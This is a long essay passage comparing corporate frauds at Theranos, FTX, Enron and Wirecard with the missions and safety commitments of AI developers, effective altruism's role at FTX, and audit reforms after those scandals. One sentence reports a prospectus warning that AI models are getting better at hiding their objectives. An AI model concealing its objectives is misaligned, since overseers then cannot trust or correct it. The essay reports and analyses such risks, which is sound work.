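Even careful people check welcome news less thoroughly than unwelcome news. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with a fake medical test. They gave students a strip of paper to dip in saliva and said its colour would reveal an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result, and about half of them repeated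 or otherwise checked the test, compared with about a fifth of the others.

That experiment was small, but the wider finding has held up fairly well. In 2019 Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, on how people judge political information. Both liberals and conservatives rated the same information more favourably when it supported their side. Investors may be more careful than students because they have money at stake, but this did not protect those who backed Theranos or FTX. Moehring (2023), in *Six Cross-Industry Lessons from the Rise and Fall of FTX*, suggests that many of FTX's investors relied on research they assumed someone else had done.

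### Doubt as disloyalty

When colleagues think they are saving lives, a person who questions the product can seem to be working against the patients. The psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young studied this conflict between fairness and loyalty in 2013. In one experiment, people asked to write about why fairness matters more than loyalty were then more willing to report wrongdoing in imagined situations than people asked to argue the reverse.

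People can say they would report someone without taking any risk, so this is limited evidence about real workplaces. The same researchers later analysed survey answers from about 42,000 American federal employees and found that moral concerns also helped predict who had reported wrongdoing. That survey is more realistic, but it cannot establish cause. Employees may also describe their motives differently after they have spoken up or stayed silent.

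### Lies that are meant to be temporary

A founder who expects the technology to work next year may see a false claim today as only premature. The accounting researchers Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman examined 49 firms that the SEC had disciplined for misstating their accounts. The first misstatement looked deliberate in about a quarter of the cases and seemed to come from excessive optimism in the rest. When the expected profits did not arrive, managers had to admit the error or cover it with a larger lie.

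Schrand and Zechman also found, in larger samples, that firms with overconfident executives were more likely to misstate their accounts. But they had to infer intent and overconfidence from records, so other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their explanation fits Theranos better than Wirecard. Holmes could have hoped that better devices would make her claims true, but no later success could have made it true that Wirecard had held €1.9 billion in trust accounts.

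### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the idea that people feel entitled to a lapse after doing something good. In a 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked students to choose a job applicant. Students who had picked an outstanding woman were then more likely to say that a different job would suit a man better. Apparently their first choice had reassured them that they were not prejudiced.

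This effect has not replicated well. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies, Irene Blanken and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones, and when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, their estimates ranged from about zero to 0.18.

There is some evidence of moral licensing in paid work. List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people for an online job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. About 20 percent more of these workers shirked part of the job than of those who weren't told. But shirking a small task is very different from falsifying a company's accounts, so moral licensing is the weakest of these four explanations for the frauds. People's reluctance to check welcome claims has the best support.

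### When a mission holds a company to account

A mission can also give people a reason to object to what their leaders are doing. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined Theranos because they believed in better blood testing, and they left when they saw that patients might receive wrong results. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

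Outsiders can use a mission in the same way. A year after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, campaigners who oppose it published an *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its legal and charitable obligations. The report card criticised OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams in about two years, though a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. Without a stated mission, the campaigners would have had less to grade.

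Published values alone are a poor guide to how a company behaves. Enron's were respect, integrity, communication and excellence. The economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found in 2015 that the values large American companies advertised had no clear link to the companies' performance, but that companies whose employees considered managers honest and ethical tended to perform better.

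A leader who sincerely believes in a mission can still lie, as can one who only uses it as cover. Holmes may well have believed that her device would eventually work, but she put Pfizer's logo on a report Theranos had written itself. It is hard to know what executives believe, so it is more useful to ask whether they let others check their claims and whether they make sacrifices for the mission.

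### The argument for staying at the frontier

OpenAI (2026) says its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's legal purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Both companies think the technology could be extremely dangerous, so they need to explain why they are building it.

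*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which calls the company's decision to build powerful AI a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that others will build it regardless, and that some of them will be less careful. On this argument, a careful company with one of the best models can study the dangers directly and influence its rivals and governments. Building such models is worthwhile if the benefit outweighs the harm of speeding up the race.

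In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how that influence can work. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. There is also some public evidence of such influence. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023.

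Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. Nobody has measured whether the gain in safety outweighs the harm from that speedup, and doing so would be very hard because it requires estimating what rivals would have done if Anthropic did not exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that careful work will make AI turn out well.

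A LessWrong essay, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, challenges the argument more directly by proposing that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, spend the time on safety and let outsiders verify the pause. It argues that less careful rivals could not catch up much in that time, and that a pause would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did. Its author adds in the comments that any leading company will manage to control AI if doing so is easy, and that Anthropic would probably fail too if it is very hard.

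That last point leaves out the cases in between, where a few months of extra care might decide the outcome. Several readers also thought that a pause would have more effect later, when more researchers at other companies were worried, and that Anthropic could probably use it only once. But if every developer waits for the others, none stops, even if all would prefer a general slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in this position. It also reports Sam Altman saying that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that the industry might have to pace development.

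The argument for staying at the frontier may be right and still shield misconduct. It turns commercial success into a safety goal, so managers can defend almost any compromise as temporary and necessary to keep up. An employee who objects may seem to be helping a less careful rival. Any developer can make the same argument, although they cannot all be the most careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, though they also want limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

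One safeguard is to say in advance what would make the company stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this commitment leaves the judgement to Anthropic. Its original safety policy came closer to a fixed rule.

### How the commitments changed

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under that policy, Anthropic had to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place for a more capable model. The company replaced this commitment in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires a public risk report every three to six months and sets safety goals that are public but not binding.

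Anthropic gave three reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. On the last point, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a more commercial reason. He told *Time* that one-sided commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

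The difficulties with testing are real, but competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are moving fast. People had also relied on the promise. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but that breaking them openly was better than breaking them silently later.

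Anthropic has since slowed some of its own work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A company that cared only about appearances would be less likely to give up six weeks when its rivals are a few months behind or ahead. Still, preventing theft also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much the delay cost.

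In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim noticed in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. OpenAI does not appear to have given a public reason for the edit. It has defended its restructuring, which happened at about the same time, as necessary to raise the money its mission requires.

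Critics have concentrated on the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission, but the removal of the phrase describing the company as free from the need to make a return matters more. OpenAI now has shareholders who expect a return, so it could hardly keep that phrase. The new wording is close to the mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also omitted "safely". OpenAI's agreement with California also gives a safety committee the power to stop a release, which is a stronger safeguard than the word was.

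Anthropic's prospectus leaves the company a lot of room to decide what its mission requires. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' concern that the company can largely choose how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic says in the filing that its trustees are independent enough to ensure it balances profit and purpose properly. Some latitude is unavoidable because no accounting rule defines the long-term benefit of humanity, but that latitude also makes a broken promise hard to prove.

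Anthropic's prospectus is far more open about bad news than Theranos was. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. Such warnings also protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks the document still plays down the danger and how much Anthropic would give up to avoid it.

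The other developers have changed course too. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition. Mark Zuckerberg had presented openly released models as Meta's way of spreading the benefits of AI, but in July 2025 he wrote that safety concerns would make the company more careful about what it released. Musk's xAI, whose stated mission is to understand the universe, began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024 without announcing it.

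## What part did effective altruism play at FTX, and how is it tied to AI safety?

FTX took its mission from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Elizabeth Holmes said her product would help people, whereas Sam Bankman-Fried mainly said that his profits would, because he promised to give them away. An FTX advertisement paired his photograph with the words "I'm on crypto because I want to make the biggest global impact for good". Customers could not tell from this whether their deposits were safe, but a man who wanted no money for himself seemed to have little reason to steal theirs. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he had swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota because it was better for his image.

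Effective altruism grew up around Oxford University from about 2009, and its early members gave mostly to charities that fight disease in poor countries. Some then argued that preventing human extinction could do more good. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. Nobody can measure, however, whether a given project cuts the risk by that much. Many effective altruists came to see advanced AI as the largest extinction risk, and the movement's donors became some of the main funders of AI safety research.

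### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A banker who gives away $100,000 a year can pay two charity workers $50,000 each, and so may do more good than by becoming a charity worker. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, of this idea in 2013, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his pay.

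In 2017 Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. Almost all the early staff were effective altruists, and so were the first backers. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. People involved told TIME that raising that much elsewhere would have taken months and that the terms would never have been as good. Alameda had almost no track record, so its backers were relying heavily on shared beliefs.

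### The warnings of 2018

Alameda's managers soon fell out with Bankman-Fried. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, recalled that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Colleagues also believed he had agreed to keep only 40 percent of the company and then registered himself as its sole owner.

In April 2018 four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. In their planning document, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and predicted that he would lie for his own gain. He refused, and they could not dismiss him. All four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

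Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky. Beckstead, a philosopher, later ran FTX's main charitable fund, and Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. TIME's sources said leaders played the warnings down as ordinary start-up squabbles or one person's word against another's. By the end of 2018 senior figures were debating whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He left it in 2019, and the centre did not explain why. MacAskill went on supporting him. When Elon Musk asked in 2022 whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!"

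The leaders have a reasonable defence. Nobody had warned them of a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. A former Alameda employee made a similar point in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, arguing that people who left before FTX existed could not have seen how it later treated customers' money. The quarrel was also partly about $4 million of cryptocurrency that had gone missing and later turned up, which made Bankman-Fried's critics look too anxious. Some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of disputes from her time at the centre.

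This answers the charge that they knew about a theft, but vouching for someone requires more confidence than not reporting him to the police. False figures, missing records and a broken promise about ownership were good reasons to stop recommending him. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, an essay in the *New Yorker*, accepts that the leaders could not have foreseen the collapse but says they had "every incentive to ignore warnings". Junior people also had a reason to stay quiet, one that did not depend on a non-disparagement agreement. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing discouraged criticism from anyone who hoped to work for the movement's organisations.

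### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm, launched its Future Fund in February 2022 with Beckstead in charge. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The FTX Future Fund (2022) published a breakdown of its first $132 million in June.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
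|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism itself | 61 | $34 million |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophes | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Everything else | 95 | $48 million |

AI received about 15 percent of the money. The largest AI grants included $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mostly on AI safety. The fund also gave over 100 people their own budgets to award, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. This helped it find small projects quickly, but it also meant that much of the small AI safety field soon had money from Sam Bankman-Fried or the power to hand it out.

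Some people were involved in both giving and receiving the money. Beckstead ran the fund and MacAskill advised it without pay, while both were trustees of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill.

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

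Charities that had already received money could lose it as well. A bankrupt company's administrators can often reclaim gifts it made while insolvent, even from people who knew nothing of the fraud, because the money should have gone to creditors. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations but did not think the smallest were worth pursuing. They had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, according to Robert Cleary's 2024 report, which Molly, an Open Philanthropy employee, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said soon after the collapse that it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

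### The stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried's group put far more into Anthropic than the Future Fund gave to all its AI grantees. It invested $500 million in late 2021 for about 13.5 percent of the company, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and no product. Mutual acquaintances had introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei.

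The investment gave Bankman-Fried little control over Anthropic. Amodei has said that he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. He said this after FTX collapsed, when having had doubts reflected well on him, but the terms do suggest some caution. Outsiders could not check the terms at the time because Anthropic's governing documents were not public. In *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter could only guess that the shares might carry no votes.

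FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay creditors. Two dozen buyers bought the first two-thirds for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investment company paid $500 million of that and Jane Street paid $100 million. The whole stake sold for about $1.3 billion, or $800 million more than it had cost.

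Bankman-Fried has complained that the administrators sold the Anthropic shares too early. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an account of the deal on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, estimates that the shares would have been worth more than $30 billion at the price range for Anthropic's public offering. But keeping them would have been another large bet with other people's money, this time on one unlisted company. Alameda also could not have turned the shares into cash during the few days in November 2022 when customers were asking for their deposits.

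### Did the philosophy cause the fraud?

People who blame effective altruism begin with Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the game really added a second Earth, and that he would keep playing. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would almost certainly end with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end with "an enormously valuable existence".

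The same game can be played with $100, staking everything each time.

| Number of bets | Chance of having anything left | Amount if every bet wins | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $200 | $102 |
| 5 | 3.5% | $3,200 | $110 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | $102,400 | $122 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | $104.9 million | $149 |

Each bet raises the average outcome by 2 percent, so someone who cares only about the average should never stop betting. But as the bets continue, nearly every player is ruined, and the average depends on a tiny chance of an enormous win.

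Most people would stop betting early because a second million dollars improves their lives less than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that donors are different, since a second million spent on malaria nets saves about as many lives as the first. On Twitter in December 2020, he discussed a bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion, a formula for maximizing the long-run growth of wealth, recommends that a person with $100,000 stake about $10,000 on it. He wrote that he would stake more like $50,000.

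Bankman-Fried's argument is sound for a small donor whose losses others can make up, but it was much weaker for him. By 2022 he was one of effective altruism's largest funders, so his ruin would close projects that nobody else was ready to fund. He was also betting with customers' deposits without their consent.

A trader can take wild risks honestly, so the accusation also depends on Bankman-Fried having judged acts only by their results. Ellison gave some evidence that he did. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian, meaning someone who thinks the right act is whatever produces the most well-being, and that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. She also said she had grown more comfortable with dishonesty over her years at Alameda. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but what she said about risk matches what he had said in public. Judge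 Lewis Kaplan brought up Bankman-Fried's willingness to gamble with the world again when sentencing him.

Defenders of the movement reply that Bankman-Fried broke its rules. After the collapse, MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried had not embodied the morals of effective altruism, as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported. The movement had published advice consistent with this defence before the collapse. Its careers service, 80,000 Hours, had advised for years against taking harmful jobs to do good with the money. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, Karnofsky published an essay warning that trying to maximise anything is dangerous and that effective altruists should hold on to ordinary decency.

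Bankman-Fried may not have believed the philosophy he professed. After the collapse, Kelsey Piper of Vox told him he had been good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it as a game. He answered that he had to be, because reputations are partly made of such talk. He later said he had meant corporate public relations, not the causes he gave to.

The comparison with the other companies favours effective altruism's defenders. Enron, Theranos and Wirecard collapsed without any involvement from effective altruism, and FTX had many of the same weaknesses, including incomprehensible accounts and a founder nobody could overrule. Many other people have worked in finance in order to donate their earnings, with no known fraud on this scale. At Alameda, effective altruists led the 2018 revolt. But effective altruists were also among the small group who stayed or joined later and took part in the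 fraud, so the movement's values did not reliably protect against it.

Ordinary greed and weak controls could have produced the fraud on their own, and no one can know whether Bankman-Fried would have behaved differently without effective altruism's philosophy. The movement's practical help is easier to establish. The movement provided Alameda's first staff and money and a public reason to trust him, and its leaders kept vouching for him after colleagues had told them not to.

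### The inquiry and the reforms

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the fraud, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (2023). The lead investigator, a former federal prosecutor, publicly confirmed that summary. Effective Ventures repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

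The charity did not publish the inquiry's report, saying that publication could expose witnesses who had spoken in confidence and waive legal protections. MacAskill and Beckstead had both cited the inquiry when they declined to answer TIME's detailed questions about the 2018 warnings. The published summary covers only knowledge of the crime, not how they handled those warnings.

The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, ran its own inquiry into the British half of Effective Ventures. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that it was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for the charity or for FTX. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The regulator found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, and it praised the other trustees for protecting the money quickly after the collapse.

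*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) gives the fullest account of the reforms. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American half of the charity in January 2023, admits that in 2022 some projects had spent money that FTX had promised but not yet paid. The charity has since replaced every member of both boards and hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. It rewrote its rules on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest, and began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. It also decided to split its projects into separate organisations, so that a bad donor to one project could no longer endanger the others.

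Robinson doubts that the new donor checks would have exposed FTX, and suggests that only an expert audit could have. Even that is optimistic, since two audit firms had approved FTX's accounts. But the charity now also gives more weight to a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. This change is directly relevant to the 2018 warnings, which were mostly about character.

Critics wanted a wider inquiry than the one Mintz conducted. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Effective Ventures presented its new boards as reform, although one director, Rebecca Kagan, had resigned because she thought reform was lacking. Robinson replies that a wider inquiry would probably fail because witnesses would have to be promised anonymity, which would leave readers unable to judge the findings. The Mintz inquiry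 and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. His objection is practical, but he also headed one of the organisations such an inquiry would examine.

### The ties to AI developers today

Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism of any frontier AI developer. Tallinn, who had lent to Alameda, led its first funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, also invested in that round. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. Amodei said that year that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". Shultz (2026) argues in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that many of the company's newly rich employees are effective altruists, though some don't say so.

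Effective altruism's ties to the Long-Term Benefit Trust have weakened. Robinson, one of the trust's first trustees, also ran the Centre for Effective Altruism for much of his term. Anthropic (2026) announced that he and Kanika Bahl, the head of the global health charity Evidence Action, left the trust in January 2026. Of the four trustees that October, Neil "Buddy" Shah had the clearest connection to effective altruism, as a former managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists follow.

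The other developers are less connected to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, and Tasha McCauley, a former trustee of Effective Ventures, lost their seats on that board after the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX, has advised xAI but distances himself from the movement. Meta has no prominent ties to it.

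In the FTX case, people who had known one another for years treated shared beliefs as a sign of honesty and discounted those who disagreed. AI safety has a similar overlap between funders, developers and evaluators. For example, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Redwood Research, one of whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. These ties are not evidence of fraud at an AI developer, and a shared interest in AI safety is an obvious reason for the same people to keep meeting. But when an evaluator from this circle approves of a developer, it helps to know whether somebody outside the circle has checked the same evidence.

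Money from Anthropic could make the overlap much stronger. Its founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 700 times what the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022. Anthropic plans to put another 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees are expected to give as well.

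Unlike Bankman-Fried, these donors own publicly traded shares in an audited company, and each can choose causes independently. But if much of the money goes to AI safety, groups that should be criticising Anthropic may come to depend on its employees and its share price. Even honest staff at these groups might hesitate to publish something that could lose them next year's budget. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the groups still have some months to decide how much of the money to accept and on what terms.

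## Did the reforms after Enron, Wirecard and FTX fix the causes?

Effective Ventures rewrote its rules after FTX, but most companies tighten their governance only when the law requires it. Enron's collapse led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the United States, and Wirecard's led to a 2021 German law. FTX's collapse added urgency to cryptocurrency rules that legislators were already drafting. The American and German laws made it harder for listed companies to publish false accounts, but did little about founder control or large companies that stay private.

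### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding $3.8 billion of costs. The act's main provisions match problems at Enron quite closely.

| Condition at Enron | Rule under Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|
| Top executives said they had not known about the false accounting | The chief executive and finance chief certify every quarterly and annual report, and a wilfully false certificate can bring 20 years in prison |
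| The controls on Andrew Fastow's deals existed mostly on paper | Managers test the company's financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives its own opinion on them |
| A member of the audit committee was also a paid consultant to Enron | Audit committee members must be independent and may not take consulting fees, and the committee hires the auditor |
| Arthur Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit | Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit |
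| The accounting profession largely policed itself | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines auditors |
| Texas law did not protect Sherron Watkins | Listed companies may not punish employees for reporting suspected fraud |

In a separate reform in 2003, accounting standard-setters replaced the 3 percent rule for side companies with a test of who would bear most of an entity's losses. Enron would have borne most of the Raptors' losses, so under the new test it would probably have had to include the Raptors in its accounts.

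The audit committee rule would have changed less at Enron. It would have removed Lord Wakeham, the paid consultant, but not Robert Jaedicke, the accounting professor who chaired the committee and heard Andersen's warnings. A law can require directors to be independent and to meet with the auditor, but it can't make them follow up on what the auditor tells them.

Requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts was meant to stop them from claiming they did not know about a fraud. The first chief executive prosecuted under this requirement was Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors still have to prove that an executive knew the accounts were false.

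The whistleblower protection also worked poorly at first. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that employees won only 3.6 percent of the cases that government investigators decided in the first three years. In 2010 Congress added whistleblower rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in large SEC cases, including those that involve private companies.

### Costs and benefits

The tests of internal controls have been the most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC had predicted an average cost of $91,000 a company, not counting the auditor's fee. A 2005 survey of 217 large companies, with average revenue of about $5 billion, put the first-year cost at $4.36 million, including that fee. Costs fell once auditors learned to concentrate on the riskiest controls. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that audit fees typically rose by $219,000, or 13 percent,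 when a company first needed an auditor's opinion on its internal controls.

The benefits are harder to measure because the act affected nearly every listed company at once, leaving few others for comparison. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could postpone the tests, so in 2010 the economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below that threshold. Those that had to comply reported profits more cautiously, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

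Weili Ge and two other accounting researchers reached a result more favourable to the reforms in 2017. They studied small companies that were exempt from the auditor's opinion between 2007 and 2014, and estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees. But they also estimated that the companies lost $719 million in earnings by not fixing weak controls, and that their shares were overvalued by $935 million because investors did not know about the weaknesses. The totals are rough because the researchers had to estimate which companies were hiding problems.

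Both studies concern small companies, for which a fixed cost takes up a larger share of revenue. A few million dollars a year is trivial for Alphabet or Anthropic, so cost is a weak reason to exempt AI developers.

The internal control tests required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act often give no warning of wrong accounts. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong. Corrections of published accounts fell from about 1,800 in 2006 to about 350 in 2020, which is encouraging but could partly mean that companies were admitting fewer errors. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014 and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, though nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the act.

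### The audit overseer in 2026

The evidence that the PCAOB's inspections improve audits is somewhat better. Some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors of American-listed companies that faced inspection with those that did not. In 2016 he reported that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak controls. In 2024 inspectors still judged that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, although the inspectors deliberately choose risky ones.

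In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have ended the PCAOB's funding and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The SEC has since removed four of the five board members and made Demetrios Logothetis chairman, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

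The PCAOB's budget has also shrunk. The board set it at $362.1 million for 2026 (PCAOB, 2025). Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still clear. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that the PCAOB expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, down from 864 a year earlier. This staff cut of about 5 percent should not by itself seriously impair the inspections.

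The changes in what the PCAOB does may matter more. NYSSCPA reported that Francine McKenna, who writes about auditing, expected enforcement to suffer most from the cuts. Umesh writes that under the new strategy, the board will direct enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but the damage at Enron and Wirecard became demonstrable only when the companies collapsed, so an overseer that waits for losses will tend to punish bad audits after the harm is done.

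In August 2026 the PCAOB was also planning to close the office that represents investors' views (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It had proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The board is also adding some capacity, including five new enforcement units, one of which is called "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

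### Germany's law of 2021

Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to Wirecard, whose shares traded in Frankfurt. Germany's reform, the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, took effect in stages from July 2021 and dealt with supervisory boards, auditors and the regulator.

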